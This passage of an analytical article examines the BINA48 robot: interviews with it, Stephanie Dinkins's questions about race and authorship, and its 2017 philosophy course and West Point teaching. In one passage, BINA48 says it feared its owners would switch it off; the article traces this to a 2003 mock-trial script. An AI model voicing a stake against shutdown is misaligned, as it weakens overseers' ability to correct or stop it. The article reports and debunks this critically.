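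Pringle also asked about the living Bina. The robot answered, "I am Bina. I am the new form," but was silent when Pringle asked whether it liked Bina and what it thought of her. Pringle thought the robot was wary of the subject. A simpler possibility is that the mindfile contained no relevant material, because an interviewer would ask Bina Rothblatt about her wife, children and brother but would have no reason to ask whether she liked Bina Rothblatt.

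At the end, the robot told Pringle, "I can't wait to evolve a little bit," so that it could be more like a human and find conversation less frustrating. In the Ford Foundation's *Conversations with a robot*, a video about the artist Stephanie Dinkins, BINA48 says almost the same two sentences. Each listener could have thought the robot was confiding in them. Duncan had told Ronson that the robot was always learning, but what it said about wanting to evolve stayed much the same from one visitor to the next.

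In 2013 Greene asked the robot about a mock trial, which it appeared to remember. It said it had been afraid that its owners would switch it off and never wake it up, and that no laws protected it. The Rothblatts had staged the trial at the International Bar Association in 2003, before the robot existed. Bina played an intelligent computer that sues to stop a company from shutting it down, and Martine played its lawyer. BINA48 recounted the fictional plot in the first person, just as it had recounted the story of the brother. A listener who did not know this history could not have told whether the robot was recounting a memory or a script.

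GQ says the robot's name includes 48 because Bina was 48 when work on it began. That cannot be right if the work began in 2007, because the computer in the mock trial was already called BINA48.

Material of this kind may also explain why a reporter for Seven Days found that the conversation flowed at some points and was stilted at others, with the robot drifting several times into unrelated subjects such as robot rights. On Duncan's screen, the reporter could see the probability the program gave that each reply would be appropriate, displayed just before the robot spoke, but these scores evidently did not prevent the drifting. The reporter for the Addison Independent's *Robot is conversant on many topics* (2012) had to come back a few days later because the face recognition, which is separate from the conversation software, had failed.

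In July 2019, nine years after Harmon's interview, the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat sent a reporter to meet the robot. The headline said BINA48 had completed university courses but stumbled in simple conversation.

### Race and authorship

Stephanie Dinkins, an American artist who trained as a photographer, began visiting BINA48 in 2014. She wanted to befriend the robot and learn who had made it, while most interviewers wanted to know whether it could think. In Conversation Project NYC's *A Conversation With Stephanie Dinkins* (2018), she asked how a Black woman had become a beacon for such advanced technology in America. In her continuing video series, *Conversations with Bina48*, she asks the robot "Who are your people?", a question that Shift Space says she has been trying to get it to answer.

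She made some headway with the friendship, and felt that the project was getting somewhere when the robot told her that thanks are not necessary between friends. In Document Journal's *In 'Conversations with Bina48,' the artist brushes with the future* (2023), she said she knew she was talking to a machine that people had fed a certain amount of data, but that at one moment it no longer felt like one.

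Conversations about race went less well. Dinkins told Scientific American, in *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her* (March 2026), that the robot's answers lacked depth and nuance for a figure that represented a Black woman. They felt "flat", which frightened her. The people behind BINA48 had good intentions, and she wondered what developers who weren't even concerned with such questions would produce. Immerse's *Community, Art, and AI* is more critical, saying that the robot often voices "the politically correct thoughts of well-meaning white programmers".

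In the Ford Foundation's video, however, Dinkins asks, "Do you know racism?" and the robot answers with a memory of a Baptist college in 1983–84, where someone told it to stay out of sight because wealthy donors were coming who "definitely don't want to see a dark face". The answer is not flat, and it very probably comes from Bina's interviews. Dinkins also says in the video that the programmers included a Black man and that the robot is "pretty true to the person in a lot of ways".

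The two reports are compatible. A mindfile can contain a vivid experience of racism, and the robot can recite it when a question matches. If the next question asks what the experience meant, or how it compares with someone else's, the program needs another stored passage and may find one written by a programmer, or none, whereas Bina Rothblatt herself could have continued the conversation. Even a perfect copy would not fully address Dinkins's point that Bina is only "one representative specimen". The public might easily take one wealthy woman's recollections as typical of Black women in general.

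Greene is interested in what people leave unsaid about the robot, such as its brown skin, which Harmon's feature showed but never commented on. She also describes a 2012 TEDx event at the Apollo Theater in Harlem, where the presenters pulled a cover off the robot in front of an audience that included many Black women. The unveiling reminded her of Sarah Baartman, the South African woman showmen exhibited in Europe in the early nineteenth century. Greene rejects the hope of escaping the body through technology, but she finds a liberating possibility in a self that remains partial and divided.

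That hope is central to Rothblatt's larger project. Nyong'o (2015) describes her as promoting a future in which her converts move beyond race, gender, disability and age to join with intelligent machines. Dinkins's conversations suggest that BINA48 did not move beyond race. Its makers gave it a Black woman's face and some of her memories, then filled the gaps with other people's words.

Terasem has responded mainly by making representation part of the robot's public work. According to a profile at Talking Galleries, BINA48 travels partly to promote "joyful diversity and representation in the A.I. space", and Bina is a co-founder of the World Against Racism Museum. Duncan took the robot to a public discussion of representation with Dinkins in 2018, and Salt Lake Magazine reports that the documentary *Love Machina* shows him receiving feedback on whether the robot adequately portrays a Black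 woman. Paste, reviewing the same film, still objected to a mostly white, mostly male team of engineers creating and operating a replica of a Black woman. Terasem could answer that objection more directly by publishing who wrote which lines.

Dinkins responded by building a different machine, *Not the Only One*, which draws on recorded interviews with three women in her family. She needed a larger body of text to support the interviews but had trouble finding any that did not stereotype Black people, so she made her own, of about 40,000 lines. That is very little text, and the machine sometimes answers correctly and sometimes talks complete nonsense, much as BINA48 did with Ronson. Dinkins told Scientific American that she prefers this to setting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty".

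BINA48's later ChatGPT upgrade added a model built without reference to Bina Rothblatt. This should make the robot's answers about race longer and smoother, but it could easily make them less like Rothblatt's own. Nobody appears to have published a full transcript of a conversation since the upgrade, so readers cannot compare the new answers with the one about the Baptist college.

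## The 2017 philosophy course at Notre Dame de Namur University

In the autumn of 2017, BINA48 joined an undergraduate class on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University, a Catholic school with about 1,600 students in Belmont, California. News reports called BINA48 the first robot to complete a college course. Because the course lasted a semester, it might have shown whether BINA48 could learn, while a journalist who met it for an afternoon could find out only what it could already do.

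The teacher, William Barry, was an associate professor of philosophy and a former high-school principal. Inside Higher Ed reported that he came across an article about BINA48 while researching Isaac Asimov's ideas about the teachers of the future. Asimov had imagined a personal teaching system for everyone. In Live Science's *AI-Driven Robot Learns the Meaning of Love, on Paper at Least*, Barry described his own version, in which he would make a mindfile of the ten best teachers in his life, combine them in one avatar and send it to places that needed help. He contacted Bruce Duncan, and BINA48 was a guest speaker in Barry's classes for several years.

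### The robot's wish

"It was really BINA48's idea to come to school," Barry told Live Science. Accounts differ on how the robot expressed this idea. According to Inside Higher Ed, it said it wanted to go to college while addressing Barry's class. According to Live Science, it mentioned on a Skype call that its batteries could last 150 years. A student asked what it planned to do with all that time, and it answered, "I want to get a Ph.D."

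Barry may have been describing the same call both times. The second account is more useful because it includes the question, without which the robot seems to have raised the subject of college by itself. The reply was also about a PhD, not an undergraduate class on love, so somebody had to turn it into a request to attend the class.

The remark about batteries was almost certainly fiction. Kavner had found the robot plugged into a desktop computer in 2012, and no ordinary battery lasts 150 years. A programmer probably wrote the line and may also have written the one about the PhD, or Bina Rothblatt may have said that one in an interview. In a program that selects stored text, the PhD reply shows that a passage about wanting a doctorate scored well against a question about plans. A robot with a lasting wish should give much the same answer when students reword the question or ask it on another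 day. Neither account mentions anyone trying this.

VOA Learning English's *World's First Robot College Student Learns About Love* reports that Barry and Duncan agreed to place the robot in the class. Barry thought his course on robot ethics might have suited BINA48 better, but he chose the one on love because the robot did not understand love and his students would have to explain it. This suggests that the mindfile did not preserve Bina Rothblatt's understanding of love, even though she is a wife and mother and BINA48 had talked to Ronson about its love for Martine.

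### Sixteen weeks on love

According to Axios' *This robot went to college*, the course lasted 16 weeks and BINA48 had 31 human classmates. The students read writers such as C. S. Lewis, bell hooks and Søren Kierkegaard and tried to define love and distinguish its kinds. BINA48 listened over Skype and replied aloud. It also visited the campus, where a photograph shows it with Duncan and a student, Alex Rodriguez. Rodriguez and BINA48 gave a presentation on the biological, sociological and intellectual sides of love.

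Barry said his students had expected the robot's lessons to be easy, because everyone knows that love is a feeling, but they soon found that they disagreed. Inside Higher Ed reported that BINA48 ended up learning "31 different versions of love". In Voice of America's *Can Someone With No Heart Know Love?*, Barry gives the same number for the definitions that surprised the students. There were 31 students, so each probably supplied one definition, and the robot may have only stored them.

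MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course (It Passed)* (2017) cites a university statement that the robot completed all the assignments, and adds that it took part in the formal exam. The San Mateo Daily Journal also mentions a final exam. Neither describes the questions, the robot's answers or the marks. Perhaps the exam was the joint presentation, in which case an examiner would have struggled to separate the robot's work from Rodriguez's.

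The best-known coursework was a debate that grew out of a discussion of love and conflict. Barry's class debated lethal and nonlethal weapons with students from an ethics course at West Point, the United States Military Academy, by exchanging YouTube videos over three weeks. Hanson Robotics' repost of McKensie's *Bina48 the Android Goes to College* (2017) calls it a Lincoln–Douglas-style debate, a format in which two speakers argue about values and cross-examine each other. Live cross-examination would have been a hard test for BINA48. With recorded videos, its team could prepare the robot's answers in advance and re-record any that went wrong, though there is no report that the students did so.

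A former mayor of Belmont judged BINA48 and its classmates the winners. A judge with no connection to either side's home town would have been better, but the more serious problem is that the verdict was for the whole team, so the humans might have won without the robot or in spite of it.

### Four quadrants

Barry taught BINA48 about love with a method he had developed in his doctoral thesis, *How Can I Improve My Life-Affirming, Need-Fulfilling, and Performance Enhancing Capacity* (Barry, 2012), to study what "quality" means in education. While he was principal of a troubled high school in New England, he interviewed students, teachers and others and sorted their answers into four quadrants.

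- The biological quadrant covers the body and how a person controls it.
- The psychological quadrant covers knowledge, competence and emotion.
- The sociological quadrant covers care for other people and working with them.
- The existential quadrant covers freedom, identity and the meaning of a life.

For example, Live Science reports that when BINA48 lectured on Eros, or passionate love, it could treat material stored in the biological quadrant as more relevant than the rest. Suppose its database held four passages containing the word "love", one each about a racing heart, jealousy, weddings and whether a life without love is worth living. A keyword search for "love" would find all four. If someone had tagged each passage with a quadrant and linked "Eros" to the biological one, the passage about the racing heart would rank first.

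This is a sensible way to improve a search. BINA48's software already used tags, and four broad ones could help it choose among passages with the same keyword. But Eros doesn't fit neatly into the biological quadrant. C. S. Lewis, whom the class read, separated Eros from sexual desire in *The Four Loves* and described it as a longing for one particular person. The filter could therefore rank a passage from Lewis on Eros lower because it was not physical enough. Barry's own thesis lists "How can I love and find love?" under the psychological quadrant.

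In the thesis, Barry drew his diagram with dotted lines because an experience need not stay in one category. A student can use the quadrants loosely, as prompts for thinking about a subject from several sides. Barry told Live Science that the method "was never meant to be an algorithm for a robot", and he has not described the rule a program would need for when to cross the lines.

### What changed in the software

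Barry and BINA48's developers prepared it for the course by giving it the kind of general knowledge any college student would have, along with material specific to the subject. He called these collections "mind files", although Terasem uses that term for records of a particular person. Lecture material on Kierkegaard might make BINA48 a better student without making it more like Bina Rothblatt.

Axios, relying on Barry's account, reported that BINA48 modified its own store of knowledge as the semester went on, worked out where a discussion was going and searched for something to contribute. Barry denied that it was "reading from a script". He was right that it had no single script, but a retrieval chatbot has thousands of short ones and picks one for each reply.

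His example of progress was a conversation about a funeral. Before the course, he said, BINA48 might have been able to define a funeral but wouldn't have known that someone coming home from one doesn't want to hear a joke. If BINA48 worked this out from class discussions, it learned something useful, but a programmer could produce the same behaviour in a few minutes with a rule that blocks jokes whenever the word "funeral" appears.

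None of the published accounts describes the changes in technical detail, lists the passages added or names the people who added them. "Modified its own store of knowledge" could therefore mean that the software saved what classmates said and used it later, or that developers typed in new material between classes. The neural network that Duncan mentioned in 2019 could also have been added during the course, in which case some of the improvement might have had nothing to do with Barry's lessons.

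### Grade or certificate

Axios wrote that BINA48 graduated from the course "with a grade of 'superior quality'", which is not a letter grade, and did not say who awarded it. Inside Higher Ed reported that the robot received a certificate of participation signed by the provost, the university's chief academic officer, and would return the next semester as a "guest student". A certificate of participation does not assess performance. Both reports could be accurate if Barry praised the robot's work in those words and the university issued the certificate.

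In a May 2018 press release, Notre Dame de Namur University cautiously described BINA48 as a "visiting student" that had "finished classes" in two of Barry's courses. The release does not mention admission to a degree, academic credit, a grade or the marking of any work. MediaPost had noted the previous December that there was no word on credit. On this evidence, BINA48 was closest to an auditor, who attends a course without earning credit. It is fair to say that the robot "completed" the course if this means that it was still taking part at the end, but misleading if it suggests that the robot met the standard required of the other 31 students.

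Barry called BINA48 the first "socially advanced" robot to complete a college course. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him, *Professor William Barry*, makes the narrower claim that he was the first full-time professor to teach a "mindfile based" AI as a visitor in an ordinary philosophy class. This is probably true, since hardly anyone else had a robot with a mindfile. In a proclamation of 8 May 2018, the city of Belmont went further and congratulated the university on being the first campus to have an advanced robot as a visiting student, though a city council has no special means of checking such a claim.

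### Did it learn anything?

The main evidence that BINA48 improved during the course is Barry's account of his students' opinions. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that many were unimpressed at first, but that by the end "overwhelmingly they thought she had gotten smarter and was more coherent". Their view deserves some weight because they had heard the robot for a whole semester, far longer than any journalist.

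There are other possible explanations, though. The students may have learned how to talk to BINA48, much as Pringle eventually found the wording that produced Asimov's laws. The speech recogniser may have adjusted to their voices, or the developers may have added better passages. The students had also spent 16 weeks trying to teach the robot and probably wanted to see progress.

Barry conceded to the same newspaper that BINA48 did well in the kinds of conversation it was programmed to recognise but quickly fell behind when people talked freely. A few months later, Live Science reported him as saying nearly the opposite, that simple questions made the robot seem basic and open-ended discussion showed what it could do. The first statement is easier to believe because it went against his interest and fits the long interviews with Ronson and Pringle, in which BINA48 most often lost track of the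 conversation when the talk was open-ended.

Barry could have settled much of this by asking BINA48 the same 40 questions about love in the first and last weeks, half on topics from the course and half on topics he had not taught. An outside philosopher could then have marked the 80 answers in random order, without knowing which week each came from. Improvement on the taught topics alone would suggest that the course material made the difference, while improvement on both would suggest a general upgrade. Barry would also have needed to log every human edit, because otherwise a good answer in December might be one that somebody had typed in during November.

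Barry's best defence of the project is that teaching the robot helped the students, which could be true even if the robot learned nothing. He told VOA that students understand and remember material better when they have to teach it, as they did with BINA48. Some students had expected a much more advanced machine and others thought it was very simple, but they became more involved once they saw that they could help it. Briana Azevedo, a philosophy student, said in the university's release that working with the robot had made her more self-aware. Having to explain love without taking anything for granted sounds like a good exercise. But Barry did not report comparing these students with an earlier class that had no robot, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and any reasonably responsive chatbot might have provided it.

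Duncan told VOA that BINA48 was aware that it was a robot, that it was based on a specific person and that it was not human but wanted to be. He concluded that, to some degree, it had "sort of an awareness of her own identity". The robot did say such things, but it also told Pringle that it was not a robot. A program can retrieve a correct sentence about itself in the same way it retrieves one about the weather in London. To support Duncan's claim, BINA48 would at least have had to give consistent answers about what it was, including to questions nobody had prepared it for.

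According to VOA, Barry and his students accepted that BINA48 could never feel love, but were pleased that it could recognise different kinds of love. Terasem's hypotheses are more ambitious, since a conscious analog of Bina Rothblatt would presumably love her wife.

Philosophers seem to have taken the news calmly. *Robot Takes Philosophy of Love Course*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarised the story in a few lines and described BINA48 as having "some form of artificial intelligence". On the prospect of robots in class, the writer joked, "I already get a few of those in my courses every semester." Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, told VOA that AI had not yet entered education on a massive scale but would do so more and more. It has since done so, mostly as chatbots on students' own computers.

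### Ethics and West Point

In the spring of 2018, BINA48 took Barry's course on the ethics of emerging technology. The class planned to ask local politicians to ban armed police drones before any police force acquired them, and the robot said in class that armed autonomous robots did not belong in American towns. Live Science noted that the students did not know what Barry thought. They might also have asked what the robot's developers thought, because somebody had to supply the material for its opinion.

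Barry had told Inside Higher Ed that BINA48 might be sophisticated enough to teach a class within a decade. Ten months later, in October 2018, he was teaching at West Point, where he and Major Scott Parsons had the robot co-teach two sessions of an introductory ethics course to almost 100 cadets. Axios' *This robot co-taught a course at West Point* (2018) describes the preparation in more detail than any report gives for the love course. Developers loaded the robot with Barry's lesson plan and material on war theory and political philosophy. Barry also had them keep it off the internet so it could not fetch answers from Wikipedia or the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The robot delivered a lecture from this material and answered questions aloud.

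Disconnecting BINA48 was a good decision because it ruled out one source of borrowed answers. The lecture still came from people, who had chosen the texts and written the lesson plan. Barry said the cadets had expected a gimmick but were "blown away" by the robot's answers, and he found it interesting that they took notes. Cadets take notes in many classes, so the note-taking is weak evidence. They also concluded that BINA48 might not suit West Point because it didn't quite keep pace with the class, the same weakness Barry had described in Belmont.

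Barry suggested that the robot might do more good in countries with low literacy rates. A talking teacher could help people who cannot read, but they would also find it hardest to check what it told them. His own teaching method guards against this. According to TEDxEverett's *Dr. William Barry*, in what he calls "artificial constructivism", a person learns something from an AI and then has a human who knows the subject confirm it. In conversation with Pringle, BINA48 had recited a letter by Einstein as its own opinion, so its pupils would have needed such a person.

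By 2020 Barry was back at Notre Dame de Namur with a different android, Maria Bot, which a technology company had built to his specifications. According to Schaffhauser's *AI Android Teaching Assistant Gives Students Hands-on Robotics Experience* (2020), it served as the teaching assistant in his ethics course. Asked about its teaching philosophy, Maria Bot recommended caring for students, being smart and "being open to working with robots, too". Barry wanted his students to learn, among other things, that "robots reflect their programming", which probably explains Maria Bot's answer.
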